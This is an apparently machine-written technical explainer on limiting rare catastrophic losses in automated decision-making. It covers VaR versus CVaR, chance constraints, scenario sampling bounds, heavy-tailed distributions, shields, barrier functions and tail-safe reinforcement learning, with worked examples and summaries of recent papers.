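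A CVaR limit allows larger losses if they are rarer. With the limit of 1,000 at 99.9%, an option like A could lose 50,000 about once in 50,000 decisions, or five million about once in five million. This trade-off makes sense only for losses the firm can survive. If losing 50,000 would bankrupt the firm, and it makes 10,000 decisions a week that each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of that loss, it will probably go bankrupt within five weeks.

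Whether A passes the CVaR limit also depends on the estimated probability of the large loss. If the firm puts it at one in 100,000 decisions, A's 99.9% CVaR falls to 490 and A passes. If the CVaR limit were set at the firm's capital of 20,000, A would pass even with the correct probability. A chance constraint with ε at one in ten billion, the per-decision share of the earlier risk budget, would exclude A under both estimates. Choosing a small enough ε matters more here than choosing between VaR and CVaR.

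### When spreading a risk looks worse

In 1999 Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have. They called a measure with all four coherent:

- If one position loses at least as much as another in every case, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a certain loss of 100 raises the risk by 100.
- Doubling a position doubles its risk.
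- The risk of two positions together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

CVaR has all four properties. VaR can fail the last one, and then it penalises diversification. Suppose the firm can put 20,000 into one bond or 10,000 into each of two. Each bond pays 2% interest but has an independent 0.8% chance of defaulting and losing all its value.

| | One bond | Two bonds |
|---|---|---|
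| Chance of losing 20,000 | 0.8% | 0.0064% |
| 99% VaR | gain of 400 | loss of 9,800 |
| 99% CVaR | loss of 15,920 | loss of 9,865 |

A single bond has a 0.8% chance of default, just under the 1% that a 99% VaR leaves out. With two independent bonds, the chance of at least one default is about 1.6%, so a default now affects the VaR. A firm that minimised its 99% VaR would therefore put all its capital into one bond, making it 125 times as likely to lose everything as if it had split the money between two.

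Whether VaR has this fault depends on the confidence level. At 99.9%, the VaR is 20,000 for one bond and 9,800 for two, so it sensibly ranks two bonds as less risky. A limit on the chance of losing the whole capital would also favour two bonds. VaR misleads when the defaults that matter are slightly rarer than its cut-off, and a bank with thousands of different loans will usually have some loans whose defaults are that rare.

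The fourth property also helps when several copies of an engine share one limit. If each of five copies has a 99% CVaR of at most 1,000, their combined 99% CVaR is at most 5,000, even if they all fail together. Adding up individual VaRs does not give such a bound. If two trading desks each held one of the bonds, each would report a VaR that is a gain of 200, but the firm's VaR would be a loss of 9,800.

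### Basel's move to expected shortfall

From 1996, the Basel Committee's rules let banks calculate the capital for their trading positions from a ten-day 99% VaR. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the committee concluded that VaR gave too little weight to losses beyond the cut-off. It proposed expected shortfall (another name for CVaR) in 2012 and adopted it at the 97.5% level in its 2016 standard.

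If losses follow a normal distribution, the lower 97.5% level keeps the requirement about the same. The 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. For distributions with heavier tails, expected shortfall is usually higher.

The change would hardly help against option A. Option A causes a large loss once in 10,000 decisions, so these losses make up only 0.4% of its worst 2.5% of decisions. The 97.5% expected shortfall averages them with the many ordinary decisions in that group, which gives a loss of about 190.

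The main objection to the change was that expected shortfall is harder to check against outcomes. A supervisor can check a 99% VaR by counting the days on which losses exceed it. A correct model should produce two or three such days in 250 trading days, and Basel's traditional test starts to penalise a bank at five. Checking a 97.5% expected shortfall over the same period means averaging about six losses, and one very large loss can determine the result.

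Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that expected shortfall alone is not elicitable, meaning that no scoring rule gives forecasters their best average score when they report its true value. Such rules exist for the mean, which can be scored by squared error, and for VaR. Without one for expected shortfall, a supervisor cannot use scores to rank two banks' forecasts of it. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel later found rules that score VaR and expected shortfall together, which resolves much of this problem. Basel's own checks still count the days on which losses exceed VaR.

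An easy check is useful only if it can detect the danger. A firm that always chose A would usually make thousands of decisions before a loss exceeded its VaR, and that loss would bankrupt it.

### Why these limits are hard to optimise

An engine has to calculate the violation probability for every option it considers. If an option's loss follows a normal distribution, this is easy. A limit of 1 in 1,000 becomes

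mean loss + 3.09 × standard deviation ≤ ℓ.

Most distributions have no such formula, so the engine has to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of prices, weather or other conditions that would break the limit. Each combination may involve hundreds of conditions.

Chance constraints can also make optimisation harder, because they often make the feasible set non-convex. A set is convex if any mixture of two permitted options is also permitted. When both the feasible set and the cost are convex, an optimiser will not get stuck at a solution that is best only locally. Suppose the firm has to divide its 20,000 between the two bonds with a 99% VaR of at most 5,000. It may put everything into either bond, or up to about 26% into one and the rest into the other, but it may not divide the money equally. The feasible set therefore has two separate parts, and an optimiser that starts in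 one may never reach the other.

With many variables, the number of separate parts can be huge. Chance-constrained problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them in a reasonable time as they grow.

One approximation, called sample average approximation, simulates a sample of outcomes and allows the option to break the limit in a fraction ε of them. The optimiser must still choose which outcomes those are, so the problem remains non-convex. A small sample also cannot show that an event is very rare. Deo and Murthy (2025), in *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization*, tried the method on a transport problem with 1,000 observations. For every target stricter than 1 in 100, its solutions broke the limit much more often than the target allowed. Their violation probability never fell below 1 in 1,000, however strict the target.

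### CVaR as a cautious substitute

Designers can avoid the non-convex shape by replacing the chance constraint with a limit on CVaR. The average of the worst cases is at least as large as the mildest of them, so CVaR is never below VaR at the same level. Any option with a CVaR of at most ℓ therefore satisfies the chance constraint. However, the CVaR limit may exclude some options that satisfy the chance constraint.

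If the loss in each outcome is a convex function of the decision, the CVaR limit gives a convex feasible set. In the bond example, a 99% CVaR limit of 10,000 allows every split between about 49:51 and 51:49, a single unbroken range. With N equally likely simulated outcomes, the optimiser has to satisfy

z + (u₁ + … + u_N)/(εN) ≤ ℓ, with uᵢ ≥ Lᵢ(x) − z and uᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Each uᵢ is the amount by which the loss in outcome i exceeds z. If the losses are linear in the decision, all these conditions are linear too, and standard software can handle many thousands of them.

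The advantage can disappear if the decision changes the probabilities, as when a firm's own orders move the market. Kurbucz points out that the problem is then typically non-convex even with CVaR.

Engineers who prefer to state limits as probabilities can use the buffered probability of exceedance. This is the fraction of worst cases whose average loss is exactly ℓ:

buffered probability = the minimum, over all z below ℓ, of E[max(L − z, 0)]/(ℓ − z).

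For option A and a limit of 20,000, the buffered probability is 5.001/20,010, or about 2.5 in 10,000, with the minimum at z = −10. The ordinary violation probability is 1 in 10,000. If the large loss were five million, the ordinary probability would stay the same, but the buffered probability would rise to 2.5%. Rockafellar and Johannes Royset introduced buffered probability in 2010 for the design of structures, where a beam that barely exceeds its limit is less dangerous than one that exceeds it tenfold. Requiring a buffered probability of at most ε is equivalent to the CVaR limit.

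### Replacing the distribution with samples

The scenario approach keeps the original loss limit but checks it only on N independent samples of the uncertain conditions. Engineers then choose the best decision that respects the limit in every sample. If the limit is convex in the decision for each sample, the whole problem is convex. This leaves open how often the chosen decision will break the limit in unsampled conditions.

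Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, answered this for problems with d decision variables. Let V be the violation probability of the chosen decision. It varies with the luck of the draw, and

P(V > ε) ≤ the sum, from i = 0 to d − 1, of C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)^(N−i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N. The right-hand side is the chance of getting fewer than d successes in N trials when each succeeds with probability ε. The number d appears because at most d of the samples determine the solution, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. The bound holds for every distribution, and for some problems it is exact.

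One example draws 1,650 points from an unknown distribution and finds the narrowest straight strip that contains them all. The strip has three variables: width, slope and height. We can be about 99.999% confident that it also contains at least 99% of the distribution.

For the bound, the engineers choose ε, the violation probability they can accept, and β, the chance that the sample gives a decision whose violation probability exceeds ε. The table uses a β of 1 in 100,000. Campi and Garatti list the first two figures for ten variables, and the others follow from the same formula.

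| ε | Samples for 1 variable | Samples for 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,146 | 2,942 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11,508 | 29,513 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 11.5 million | 29.5 million |

Dividing ε by ten multiplies the required sample size by about ten. Raising the confidence level increases it much less. With one variable, lowering β from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in ten billion only doubles the sample size.

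With 2,942 samples, there is a 75% chance that A's large loss never appears. The engine may then accept A without violating the guarantee, because A's violation probability of 1 in 10,000 is far below 1 in 100. With 29.5 million samples, the loss would appear about 3,000 times.

An engine that makes one decision a minute would need 56 years to record 29.5 million real outcomes. The samples for such a strict limit must therefore come from a simulation, and the guarantee covers only the distribution the simulation uses. Each sample also adds a constraint the optimiser must satisfy.

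In *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization*, Choi, Deo and colleagues (2026) quote a requirement of 7,992 samples for ε = 1 in 1,000, one variable and 95% confidence. That figure comes from a simpler, looser bound, and solving the Campi-Garatti formula directly gives 2,995. Each sample adds a constraint, and even 2,995 constraints can be too many for a controller that has to recalculate its plan several times a second.

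One method draws far fewer samples and makes each one harsher. For a portfolio, this means multiplying the loss in every sample by a factor s. Suppose losses follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The loss exceeded once in 1,000 cases is 6.9, and the loss exceeded once in a million is 13.8, twice as large. A decision that can withstand double the 1-in-1,000 loss can therefore withstand the 1-in-a-million loss. If ε is the allowed probability of catastrophe, the number of samples required grows with (1/ε)^(1/s^α) instead of 1/ε, where α describes how fast the tail thins and is 1 for the exponential distribution and 2 for the normal.

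The guarantee applies only when ε is small enough. Otherwise, the probability of catastrophe can exceed the target. For a normal distribution, multiplying the 1-in-1,000 loss of 3.09 standard deviations by the theory's suggested factor of √2 gives 4.37. The chance of exceeding 4.37 is about six in a million, when the target is one in a million. Designers who use the method should therefore test the final decision separately. The method also does not apply to tails that follow a power law.

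### What heavy tails change

A heavy tail thins so slowly that single extreme events dominate totals and averages. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which

P(L > t) = (m/t)^a for t of at least m.

Here m is the smallest possible loss and a is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail. The distribution looks the same at every scale: once a loss has exceeded any level v, the chance that it also exceeds 2v is 2^(−a), however large v is. The average of the losses above v is therefore always the same multiple of v, which gives

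VaR = m × ε^(−1/a) and CVaR = a/(a − 1) × VaR.

With m = 100 and ε = 0.001, an index of 3 gives a VaR of 1,000 and a CVaR of 1,500. An index of 1.1 gives a VaR of about 53,000 and a CVaR of about 587,000, which is 11 times the VaR. If the index is 1 or less, CVaR is infinite. A CVaR limit then excludes the option at any position size, while a chance constraint can still allow a small position.

By the same calculation, Basel's change from 99% VaR to 97.5% expected shortfall would multiply the measured risk by about 1.1 for an index of 3 and by almost five for an index of 1.1.

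The ratio of CVaR to VaR also determines how much profit a firm loses by limiting CVaR instead of the violation probability. Blanchet and colleagues studied problems in which a firm maximises profit while keeping the violation probability below ε. As ε shrinks, the profit under the CVaR limit approaches the best possible profit if the tails are light, but only 1 − 1/a of that profit if they follow a power law. With a single position, the profit falls short because the firm can hold at most ℓ divided by the VaR or CVaR of one unit, depending on which is limited, so a CVaR 1.5 times the VaR cuts the position to two-thirds.

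| Tail | CVaR/VaR at 1 in 1,000 | CVaR/VaR at 1 in a million | Share of best profit in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.09 | 1.04 | 100% |
| Pareto, index 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 80% |
| Pareto, index 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Pareto, index 1.1 | 11 | 11 | 9% |

The test case was an investor who sells ten overvalued stocks short. When losses were heavy-tailed with a tail index of 5, the ratio between the two profits came close to the predicted 0.8 at the strictest limits.

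The smaller position earns less profit but is safer. At an index of 3, a position two-thirds the size breaks the limit only 30% as often as the designers allowed. Deo and Murthy found a similar effect in problems where a company has to provide enough capacity, such as electricity supply or ambulances. The CVaR solution has nearly the right proportions but is too expensive by a constant factor, so they keep the proportions roughly fixed and reduce the total until the chance constraint only just holds. This recovers most of the extra cost but gives up the safety margin, which makes sense only if the designers trust their estimate of the tail. For a loss that would end the firm, keeping the margin may be better.

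Heavy tails also make the results of the scenario approach vary widely from sample to sample. The largest sampled loss determines the size of a single position. If losses follow an exponential distribution, the largest of 30,000 samples usually falls between 9 and 13 times the average loss. If they follow a Pareto distribution with index 1.1, the 95th percentile of the largest loss is about 40 times the 5th percentile, so two teams that follow the same procedure could choose positions that differ by a factor of ten or more. The Campi-Garatti guarantee still holds, because it applies to every distribution, but the profit depends heavily on luck. Blanchet and colleagues show that this variation persists however many samples the teams draw.

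Formulas from large-deviations theory, the mathematics of rare events, can approximate the tail without samples. For power-law tails, these formulas give a convex problem whose solution approaches the best possible one as the allowed probability ε shrinks. For lighter tails, the solution can exceed ε. In one example with ten independent losses, the actual probability is about ten times the limit.

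### Sampling methods for heavy tails

A heavy tail also makes one kind of sampling easier. With a Pareto index of 3, a loss above 500 is only eight times as likely as a loss above 1,000, and the same ratio holds for 50,000 and 100,000. Engineers can therefore sample only losses above half the critical loss. One in eight of those samples will exceed the critical loss, however rare it is overall. At a violation probability of 1 in 10, the Campi-Garatti bound requires only 285 samples for ten variables. This works less well with an exponential tail, where a one-in-a-million loss is a thousand times rarer than a loss half its size.

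*Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-Tailed Chance Constrained Optimization* turns this into a general method. It first finds a region that contains every outcome in which any plausible decision could violate the constraint. It then samples only from that region and replaces ε with ε divided by the region's probability. For 15 variables and a 1 in 1,000 limit on the probability of violation, the method needs about 2,000 samples. The Campi-Garatti bound requires fewer than 40,000, so comparing the method with an older bound that requires more than 200,000 overstates the improvement. The method's sample size doesn't grow as the limit becomes stricter, and with high probability the solution's objective value stays within a constant factor of the optimum.

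CVaR limits also need many samples. Kurbucz notes that an estimate of the 95% CVaR relies on only about 5% of the draws. A 99.9% CVaR estimated from 10,000 draws relies on just ten. If the firm simulates option A 10,000 times, the large loss has a 37% chance of never appearing, in which case the estimated CVaR is a gain of 10. The estimate is a loss of 4,991 if the large loss appears once and 9,992 if it appears twice.

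Importance sampling reduces this variation by drawing dangerous outcomes more often and giving each a smaller weight. The firm could draw the large loss in half of its simulations and multiply each of those losses by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. With 10,000 draws, the estimate would usually be within 2% of 4,991.

Senapati and colleagues combine importance sampling with a rescaling of the problem, so that the optimiser works with numbers of ordinary size even when ε is tiny. For CVaR limits and power-law tails, the method's running time hardly increases as the events become rarer. The method requires a tail index above 2, so it does not cover the heaviest tails, such as the one with an index of 1.1. It also needs a model of the tail to calculate the weights. In the option A example, the weight of 0.0002 is calculated from the probability of 1 in 10,000, so the firm has to know that probability beforehand.

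## Sequences of decisions and states of no return

A car is travelling towards a wall at 28 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second each second, so it needs 28²/(2 × 8) = 49 metres to stop. At 60 metres from the wall, the driver can still brake in time. Half a second later, at the same speed, the car is 46 metres away and will hit the wall even if the driver brakes fully. A decision system that only checked for a collision within the next half-second would have allowed the car to keep its speed. When a system makes many decisions in a row, it also has to check whether each decision leaves it able to avoid a catastrophe.

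### Deleting the states that lead to ruin

A Markov decision process models such a sequence by listing the states a system can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state. The firm from the earlier examples, for instance, could be sound, indebted, distressed or bankrupt.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | hold | sound |
| Sound | borrow | indebted |
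| Indebted | repay | sound 99%, distressed 1% |
| Indebted | extend the loan | indebted 90%, distressed 10% |
| Distressed | sell everything | sound 50%, bankrupt 50% |
| Distressed | wait | indebted 20%, bankrupt 80% |
| Bankrupt | none | bankrupt |

The safe set contains the states from which some course of action is certain to avoid bankruptcy. Designers can find it by elimination:

1. Start with every state except the catastrophic one: sound, indebted and distressed.
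2. Delete each state where no action is sure to lead to a state still in the set. This removes "distressed", because both of its actions can bankrupt the firm.
3. Do the same with the smaller set. Now "indebted" goes too, because both of its actions can lead to distress.
4. Stop when a pass deletes nothing. The firm can stay sound by holding, so "sound" remains.

The safe set contains a single state, and the only action allowed there is to hold. The rule excludes borrowing, although a loan does no harm by itself and the firm would go bankrupt only if it had bad luck twice.

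Under this rule, a 1% chance of distress counts as much as a certainty. To compare risks, designers can calculate V(s), the lowest probability of catastrophe that any course of action can achieve from state s. It is 1 for bankruptcy, and for every other state

V(s) = the minimum, over all actions a, of the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′).

The calculation starts with V = 0 for every state except bankruptcy and applies the formula repeatedly. After k rounds, V(s) is the lowest probability of going bankrupt within k decisions.

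| Rounds | Sound | Indebted | Distressed | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5% | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5% | 50% | 100% |

The best choice for an indebted firm is to repay immediately, which leaves a risk of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5%. The only state where V is zero is also the only state in the safe set, so the two calculations agree.

The designers might now allow any action that leads to a state with a V of 1% or less, which would let the firm borrow. But once it has repaid, it can borrow again. Each loan carries a 0.5% risk of bankruptcy, so the cumulative risk over 100 loans is 39%. The engine therefore has to count each loan's risk against a risk budget for the whole period.

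### Shields and barrier functions

A shield is a program between the engine and the world that enforces the safe set. For each state, it holds a list of the actions that are sure to keep the system inside the set, and it replaces any other action the engine proposes with one from the list. The engine can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the guarantee depends only on the shield and the model it was built from.

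The shield's protection depends on that model being correct. Suppose the firm's records contain no case in which repaying a loan led to distress, so the designers model repayment as always succeeding. The elimination then deletes "distressed" but keeps "indebted", and the shield lets the firm borrow. The firm still has a 39% chance of bankruptcy over 100 loans. The shield would report no problem until the firm was already in distress, where every action can bankrupt it.

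Lists work for four states but not for a robot whose position and speed can take any value. Control engineers instead use a control barrier function h(x), which is zero or positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. At each step, the system may take only actions that satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state),

where α is a number above 0 and at most 1. If h starts positive, it can shrink towards zero but never cross it.

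Suppose a robot is h metres from the top of a staircase, and α is 0.2. The robot may cover at most a fifth of the remaining distance in each step. Starting five metres away, it may move at most one metre, then 0.8, then 0.64, and it never reaches the edge. If its controller proposes a first step of three metres, the safety layer shortens it to one.

Suppose the floor is slippery and the robot slides an extra 0.1 metres per step, which the model leaves out. Even if it measures its distance correctly each time, a robot that always takes the longest permitted step goes over the edge on its eleventh step. If the designers know that the slide is never more than 0.1 metres, they can subtract it and limit each step to 0.2h − 0.1 metres. Within half a metre of the stairs, that limit is negative and the robot has to back away, which it cannot do if there is a wall behind it.

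*Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) uses this method in a system that trades to offset the risk of options. A learned policy proposes a trade, and an optimiser finds the closest trade that satisfies the barrier condition and other limits, such as those on the size and speed of trading. The system records which limit forced the change so that an auditor can follow it. In simulated markets, the system broke no hard limit whenever the optimiser could find a trade without relaxing any condition, but that is nearly true by definition. The harder cases are those where the optimiser must relax a condition, or where the real market differs from the model by more than the proof allows.

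### A limit on the average

Researchers who train agents by trial and error often have no model from which to compute a safe set. Their standard tool is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost to each step and a limit on the average total. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state, and an episode is one run from start to finish. With reward rₜ and cost cₜ at step t, and a budget d, the task is to find the policy that

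maximises E[r₀ + r₁ + … ] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … ] ≤ d.

A limit d on the average total cost can limit the probability of catastrophe exactly. If the cost is 1 at the step when the firm goes bankrupt and 0 at every other step, the average total cost is the probability of bankruptcy. But a policy can meet a limit on an average by choosing at random. If d is 0.001 and the firm has one opportunity to borrow, at a 0.005 risk of bankruptcy, the best policy may be to borrow with a probability of one in five. The average risk is then 0.001, but a firm that does borrow still runs a risk of 0.005.

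When costs build up during an episode, a limit on the average cost still allows single episodes to go far over that limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a budget of 25 and a policy whose cost is zero in 90% of episodes and 100 in the other 10%. The average cost is 10, well within the budget, but one episode in ten reaches four times the budget.

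### Why a tail limit does not split into steps

The average total cost of a sequence of decisions is the sum of the average costs at each step, even when the steps depend on one another, so an algorithm can estimate each step separately and add up the results. In *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, Kim and Jang (2026) use a small example to show that the probability of the total exceeding a budget cannot be broken down this way.

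Two maintenance plans each have two stages, and each stage costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under the first plan, one coin toss decides both stages, so the total is 0 or 2. Under the second, each stage has its own toss, so the total is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Both plans cost 1 on average, but with a budget of 1, the first overruns half the time and the second a quarter of the time. With ten stages and a budget of 9, the first still overruns half the time, while the second does so about once in 1,000. Analysing each stage separately can't distinguish the plans, because each stage has the same cost distribution in both. Boole's inequality doesn't help either, because it bounds the probability that at least one stage goes wrong, and here no individual stage goes wrong when the total exceeds the budget.

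Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, deliberately limit the tail of single steps instead. They pool the steps of all episodes and apply CVaR, the average over the worst fraction, to that pool. This turns the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning with an altered reward and one extra variable, so standard training software can solve it. The method suits systems where the danger is one terrible step better than systems where harm accumulates. For example, one robot might have one collision in each of 100 episodes, while another has 100 collisions in one episode and none in the other 99. Leaving aside the lower weight that the method gives to later steps, the two pools are identical, so the method treats the robots as equally risky.

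Designers can limit the total cost itself by adding the remaining budget to the state. Suppose an episode has two steps and a budget of 25. The first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. At the second step, the engine can choose a cautious action that earns 4 at no cost, or a bold one that earns 10 and costs 0 or 20 with equal probability. An engine that doesn't track its spending can stay within budget in every episode only by always taking the cautious action, which earns 4. If it always takes the bold action, it exceeds the budget in a quarter of episodes. An engine that tracks its budget takes the bold action when it has 25 left and the cautious one when it has 15. It never exceeds the budget and earns 7 on average.

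With the remaining budget b in the state, the recursion for V works again:

V(s, b) = the minimum, over all actions a, of the average of V(s′, b − cost of the step),

where V is 1 as soon as b falls below zero, and 0 if the episode ends before that. The price is a larger problem. A model with 1,000 states and a budget of 25 whole units needs 26,000 entries, and the calculation still requires the probability of each next state. There is also a quirk in the goal. Once an episode has overrun, a limit on the probability of overrunning gives the engine no further reason to be careful, because the episode already counts as a violation.

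Kim and Jang study cases without such a model, where a planner has only records of past treatments or repairs, so they score a fixed list of complete plans. For each plan, they estimate the distribution of total cost, exclude the plan if the estimated chance of an overrun exceeds the limit, and pick the best of the rest. With 100 plans and about 50,000 independent cost samples for each, a planner can be 99% sure that no accepted plan's true chance of an overrun is more than one percentage point above the limit, if the samples come from the true distribution. This margin is useful for a 5% limit on crew hours, but far too coarse for a one-in-a-million limit on deaths.

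Some problems allow a strict cap on every run with only a modest loss in average performance. *Pure Tail Constraints for Online Problems* (Basiak, Bienkowski and colleagues, 2026) analyses a bidder who must reach an unknown threshold by making higher and higher bids, and who pays for all of them. The bidder picks a random starting point and multiplies each bid by a factor r. The total is then at most r/ln r times the threshold on average, and never more than r²/(r − 1) times. A factor of 2.72 gives the best possible average, 2.72, with a worst case of 4.30. A factor of 2 lowers the worst case to 4, the lowest possible, but raises the average by about 6%, to 2.89. Basiak and colleagues prove that no bidding scheme with this cap can achieve a lower average.

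### Worst episodes in simulated robots

Tetteh and Fleming measured how large the tail is for standard methods. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In the navigation tasks, a robot has to reach goals or press buttons, and each safety violation, such as entering a hazard, adds 1 to that step's cost. The cost budget was 25 per episode.

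Tetteh and Fleming tested five algorithms that all aim to keep the average cost within the budget. Three of them (SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian) penalize cost and increase the penalty while the average is too high. CPO and FOCOPS build the limit into each update of the policy. After training, Tetteh and Fleming ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest episode costs.

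| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Reward | Average cost | Worst-tenth cost | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
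| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |

The worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The highest figure comes from a single training run, and only PointGoal1 has results for all five algorithms. In eight of the nine rows, the average cost was also over the budget, so these policies were unsafe even by the standard test of average cost. Only CPO fits the paper's title, because its average cost of 19 would pass that test while its worst tenth of episodes had a cost of 139. It also earned little reward.

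Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and PointButton1:

- A learned version of the safe set, in which the robot pursues reward only where a network predicts that it can still avoid hazards.
- The remaining budget as part of the state, with a penalty in place of the reward once the robot has overspent.
- A penalty that rises with the tail of recent episodes instead of their average.
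- A network that predicts the distribution of future cost for each action, so that training can penalise the worst part of it.

All four failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, but on PointGoal1 the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, it stayed between 200 and 420 in the last two kinds of run. A robot that stood still would also earn nothing but would probably touch few hazards, so some of these policies seem to have been worse than doing nothing. This suggests that the training failed, not necessarily that the tasks make a safe tail impossible. The budget-as-state recursion is exact when the model is known, but here a network had to learn it from experience, and the penalty began only after the robot had exceeded its budget.

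Results were much better on locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body has to run without exceeding a speed limit and each step above the limit adds 1 to the cost. Tetteh and Fleming's method, OQ-SAC, explores optimistically and penalises the worst quarter of predicted costs. It kept the worst-tenth cost within the budget in every training run on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, it did so in four runs out of five and slightly exceeded the budget in the other, with a cost of 28.3. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, SAC-Lagrangian had an average reward of 3,255 and a worst-tenth cost of 597, while OQ-SAC had an average reward of 2,868 and a worst-tenth cost of zero.

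The success doesn't depend on OQ-SAC. Versions without one or the other of its two special features were also safe on both tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried them. Training an ordinary algorithm with a budget of 5 or 10 and judging it against a budget of 25 was sometimes enough, though they tested this with only one training run per setting. OQ-SAC failed on four navigation tasks, as the others did.

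They argue that a method can control the tail only if the policy often produces episodes that are both safe and productive. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's episodes stayed within the budget and earned a high reward, while on PointButton1 only 7% stayed within the budget. Even a high share of safe episodes does not guarantee control of the tail. In a PointGoal1 test with two hazards, 94% of episodes stayed within the budget, but the worst tenth averaged 116.

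The difference may be that a runner can always slow down, whereas a navigating robot has to find its way through hazards in a new layout each time. The study can't confirm this, because every task with a safe tail was a locomotion task. Each tail figure averages only ten episodes per policy, and most results rest on three training runs. A policy that passed this test could still have one ruinous episode in 1,000.

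### Learning without fatal trials

The simulated robots could enter hazards thousands of times while they learned. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use the "Heaven or Hell" problem to describe what happens when an agent cannot recover from a mistake. The agent has two indistinguishable buttons, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No algorithm can do better than guess, and the first guess cannot be undone. To learn safely, an agent therefore needs additional information.

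One possibility is to start learning from a control that is known to be safe. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) assumes that the designers have at least one such control and can reset the system from some states. Real systems often allow resets only early on. For example, operators can restart a batch of chemicals only before the irreversible reactions begin. The algorithm also relies on the system behaving smoothly, so that a small change in the control changes its effect only slightly.

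Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, apply the idea to drug doses, where a dose of zero causes no side effects. Their algorithm limits the toxicity that each patient actually experiences, and not just its average. If g is the strength of the dose, from 0 to 1, m the average toxicity of a full dose for this patient, κ a measure of how much toxicity varies, and τ the limit, then the chance of exceeding the limit is at most δ if

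g × (m + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

With m = 2, κ = 1, τ = 1 and δ = 1%, the strongest permitted dose is about 0.20. A limit on average toxicity would allow 0.5, but about half of such patients would then exceed the limit if toxicity is as likely to be above average as below. Because m is unknown at first, the algorithm uses the worst value that fits the data and can raise the dose as more data come in. The 1% applies to each patient, so the chance that at least one exceeds the limit still grows with the number of patients. The method also doesn't suit the insulin pump, for which a dose of zero is not safe.

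A starting policy can play the same role for longer sequences of actions. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that its algorithm SOOPER satisfies the safety constraint in every episode while it learns. The algorithm's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

The starting point matters even when the optimiser works only inside a simulation. *Safe Start* (Lam and Meesena, 2026) studies optimisers that improve a decision in small steps, each proportional to the slope of the objective. Suppose such an optimiser uses the CVaR formula from the previous section to find the loss that a standard normal variable exceeds once in 100,000 cases, which is about 4.26. The slope can be as steep as 100,000 to the left of that point, where the risk is too high, but is never more than 1 to the right. From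 a start at 0, with a step size of 0.0001, the optimiser jumps to about 5 and then needs more than 7,000 steps to come back. A smaller step size avoids the jump but makes the approach from the left slow. Starting on the right, which is the safe side, avoids both problems, provided that the simulation also samples the rare events efficiently. This saves computing time but doesn't prevent any harm, because the losses are only simulated.

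An agent can also decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), the agent sees a case and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well in familiar cases, and its reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance from them. If the reward is 0.5 in the most familiar case and L is 2, the reward cannot be negative within a distance of 0.25 from that case.

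Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always tries the policy on its first case can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar cases are common enough to make the average distance infinite. Standard algorithms do something similar, since they begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut also prove that if every case is far from familiar, no algorithm can safely learn whether the policy works there, because abstaining teaches it nothing. Their own algorithm acts only within a trusted distance and stops wherever the evidence already shows harm. That distance grows with the planned number of decisions, because a longer run can absorb a larger mistake. This is a weakness for a firm with fixed capital, since a loss that is small relative to the gains from a million decisions could still bankrupt it on the first day.

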